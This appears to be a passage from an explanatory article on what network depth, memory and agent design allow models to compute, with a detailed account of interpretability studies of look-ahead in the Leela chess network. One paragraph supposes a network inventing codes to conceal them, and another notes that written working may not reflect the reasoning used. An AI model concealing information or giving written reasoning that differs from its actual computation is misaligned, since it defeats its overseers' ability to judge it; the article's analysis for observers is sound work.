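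A network can also gain steps without writing anything, by running the same layers several times, so an observer who counts only visible steps would underestimate it. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that such *looped* transformers can do everything that transformers can do with the same number of deterministic written steps, and strictly more when that number is logarithmic in the input length. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that if the input includes enough blank tokens to serve as workspace, a transformer with logarithmically many layers can solve every problem in the class NL, which includes finding routes along one-way streets.

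If an 80-layer model without loops gives a good plan without writing any working first, an observer can rule out that it made 1,000 decisions, each depending on the last and each taking its own layer. If the model first wrote 1,000 lines of working, that explanation becomes possible. But the lines show only that the model had enough steps available, not that it used those steps for the reasoning written in the lines.

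### Programs built around a model

Many AI agents are programs that call a language model repeatedly. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, a single-author preprint from February, matches common designs to classes of automata:

| Design | Equivalent machine |
|---|---|
| Language model with a finite context window | Finite automaton |
| Agent that splits a task into sub-tasks and returns to the parent task after each one | Pushdown automaton |
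| The same agent with unlimited access to its own past results | Turing machine |

A *pushdown automaton* is a finite automaton with a stack of notes, and it can read only the top note. It suits an agent that splits up tasks, because the agent must finish its current sub-task before it can continue with the one below it on the stack. This holds if each task can have only a limited number of sub-tasks. Letting the agent explore several branches, as some systems do, gives it the power of a nondeterministic pushdown automaton but doesn't make it a Turing machine.

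Letting the agent search its own records doesn't necessarily help either. If each search query depends only on what is in the context window, the agent can form only finitely many queries, but it needs a way to refer to an unlimited number of past results.

Access to past results can also save a lot of time. Viriyasuthee uses the example of Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. An agent that starts afresh on every sub-task would need about 1.7 million sub-tasks to reach the 30th number, because it would keep recalculating the same numbers. If it could look up its earlier answers, it would need only about 30.

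The first row of the table rules out very little that a particular agent might do, because a finite automaton with 4.25 million bits of memory has about $10^{1{,}280{,}000}$ states. The table is more useful as a warning that the model's design doesn't determine the limits of the program around it. A model that couldn't keep a long plan in its context window might still follow one stored in a file.

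### Limits at a fixed size

Some results give actual numbers for networks of a particular size. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, study questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the mother of Ann's teacher?" The input lists a teacher for each of $n$ children and a mother for each of $n$ teachers. Consider a single layer with $H$ attention heads (separate copies of the attention mechanism), $d$ numbers per position and $p$ bits per number. It can't answer every such question correctly if

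$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n.$$

With 8 heads, 64 numbers per position and 16 bits per number, the left side is $8\times 65\times 16=8{,}320$. For 1,000 children, the right side is about 9,966, so the layer must get some questions wrong. Roughly, the layer has to collect information about the mothers before it has computed which teacher matters, and the full list of mothers is too long to pass on.

A second layer can remove this obstacle. If each fact occupies a single position, one layer can find Ann's teacher and the next can look up that teacher's mother. The bound therefore rules out an explanation in which a small layer does both lookups at once, but it rules out little in a network with dozens of layers.

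*Recurrent* networks have a different weakness. They read one token at a time and update a state of fixed size instead of storing earlier tokens, so the size of the state limits what they can copy, however many layers they have. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a separate limit on combining facts for one layer of a state-space model, a modern type of recurrent network.

Suppose the network's state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. If it reads random tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536, each token carries 16 bits, so the state has just enough values to distinguish all strings of 4,096 tokens. By the same counting argument as for the telephone number, the network can't reliably repeat a random string of 5,000 tokens. It could reproduce at most one in $2^{14{,}464}$ of them. Ordinary prose is much more predictable, so the network might be able to store a longer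 passage in compressed form.

A transformer can copy the 5,000 tokens easily, because they stay in its context window, where it can look back at each one. A recurrent network has the advantage in the cup problem, because it can update the order at every swap. Viriyasuthee notes that standard recurrent networks can recognise anything that a finite automaton can, whereas transformers are weaker.

These limits affect how an observer should interpret mistakes. If the recurrent network invents some of the codes when it repeats a list of 5,000 random ones, that isn't good evidence that it wants to conceal them, because it had no room to store them all. If it invents codes in a list of 100, which its state was large enough to hold, the observer needs another explanation. The network may want to conceal the codes, but it may also have learned to use its memory badly.

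### What 15 layers allow a chess network to do

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program. It normally combines a transformer with a separate search through possible continuations, but the transformer can also choose a move on its own in a single pass. A natural explanation of its play is that it has the goal of winning and chooses moves by looking ahead.

The most closely studied version has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token and keeps 768 numbers for each. Since it uses most of its parameters once per square, a pass takes roughly 7 billion multiplications. An exhaustive six-ply search covers about 1.8 billion positions, so the network would have fewer than four multiplications for each. An observer can therefore safely reject the explanation that the network examines every position separately.

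The layer count also rules out long searches that examine one position at a time and use the result to choose the next, because they would run out of layers after a few dozen positions at most. Ordinary pruning works this way, and a four-ply search examines about 2,400 positions even with ideal pruning.

But a network with 15 layers could follow several promising lines at once, each for a few plies. If each ply took one layer to look ahead and another to bring the result back, the network could look seven plies ahead. This isn't a strict limit, because one layer might handle several plies by recognising a familiar pattern. A network that recognised patterns and never looked ahead would also fit within 15 layers, so researchers have had to look inside Leela to find out which it does.

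### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, provided the first evidence that Leela's network looks ahead. They adapted the network to receive only the current board, so it couldn't carry over a plan from an earlier move. They selected about 22,500 of 900,000 online puzzles, choosing ones that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. Each had one winning line of at least three plies (the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move).

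Researchers ran the chess network Leela on each puzzle and again on a slightly altered board where a different move was best. They then copied the activations for a single square in a single layer from the altered run into the original one. If this changed Leela's choice of move, those activations must have held information the choice depended on.

In layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square where the player's *next* move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive unrelated square, the effect was equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

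Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the landing square of the third ply back to that of the first. The network has about 1.5 million attention values, and setting a single one in this head to zero cut the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. It predicted the third ply with 92% accuracy after layer 12. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters reached only 15%, so the probe wasn't computing the move by itself.

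This is strong evidence that Leela represents and uses future moves. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions where look-ahead was especially likely, and they tested only one line of play in each. They didn't show that the network compares alternatives.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer lines and found signs of look-ahead to the fifth ply and, more weakly, the seventh. Cruz also studied 609 positions with two roughly equal first moves. Disrupting information about the third ply of one line often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other, as one would expect if it was comparing the two lines. Cruz couldn't determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

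A newer 15-layer version of Leela also seems to evaluate moves in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke its whole computation down into simpler components. They compared the 100 components that most influenced each of its top two moves and found an average overlap of only 7%. This fits the network's depth, since 15 layers are too few to evaluate many moves one after another.

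Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a different chess transformer, with 270 million parameters, and tested it on positions very unlike its training data. It consistently chose legal moves, which a table of memorised positions couldn't do. But in a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions, it played worse than programs that search explicitly. This suggests that any look-ahead it has learned doesn't fully replace search.

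### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

Even if a network looks ahead, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, they found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

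In 68% of these puzzles, Leela played a quiet move instead of the winning one. Leela also estimates its chances in any position, and in 97% of the puzzles its estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. This suggests that an observer who saw only the moves might wrongly conclude that Leela values safety more than winning.

The network's goal might instead be to imitate search, because its training rewarded it for matching the moves that Leela's search preferred. But when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it devoted an average of 93% of its effort to the correct move. Winning and imitating the search therefore required the same move, and neither goal explains the move Leela played.

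The best-supported explanation is that the last layers favour safe play, which probably works well in most games, even in positions where it does harm. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the numbers in one late layer to reduce the network's emphasis on the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

Lin and colleagues describe a position in which the newer version of Leela could give checkmate at once, but assigned that move a probability of only 29% and preferred a pawn capture at 36%. Removing one of Leela's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability of the winning move to 92%. Fifteen layers are more than enough to find a mate in one, so a lack of depth doesn't explain the mistake. It seems to have resulted from giving too much weight to defence, rather than from having a goal other than winning.

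Such mistakes are rare. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports that this version solves 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. The number of layers could explain the decline, since a mate in five is nine plies long, but longer puzzles also require more correct moves in a row. After a further 2,000 training steps, the same network's score on mates in four rose from 77% to about 81%. Its number of layers hadn't changed, so that can't have caused the failures that the extra training removed.

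In normal use, Leela's search runs the network many times before each move, and with enough time it finds the wins that the network alone misses. The 15 layers therefore limit each run but not the whole program. If Leela plays a combination 12 plies deep, an observer needs to know whether the search was running before inferring anything about the network from the move.
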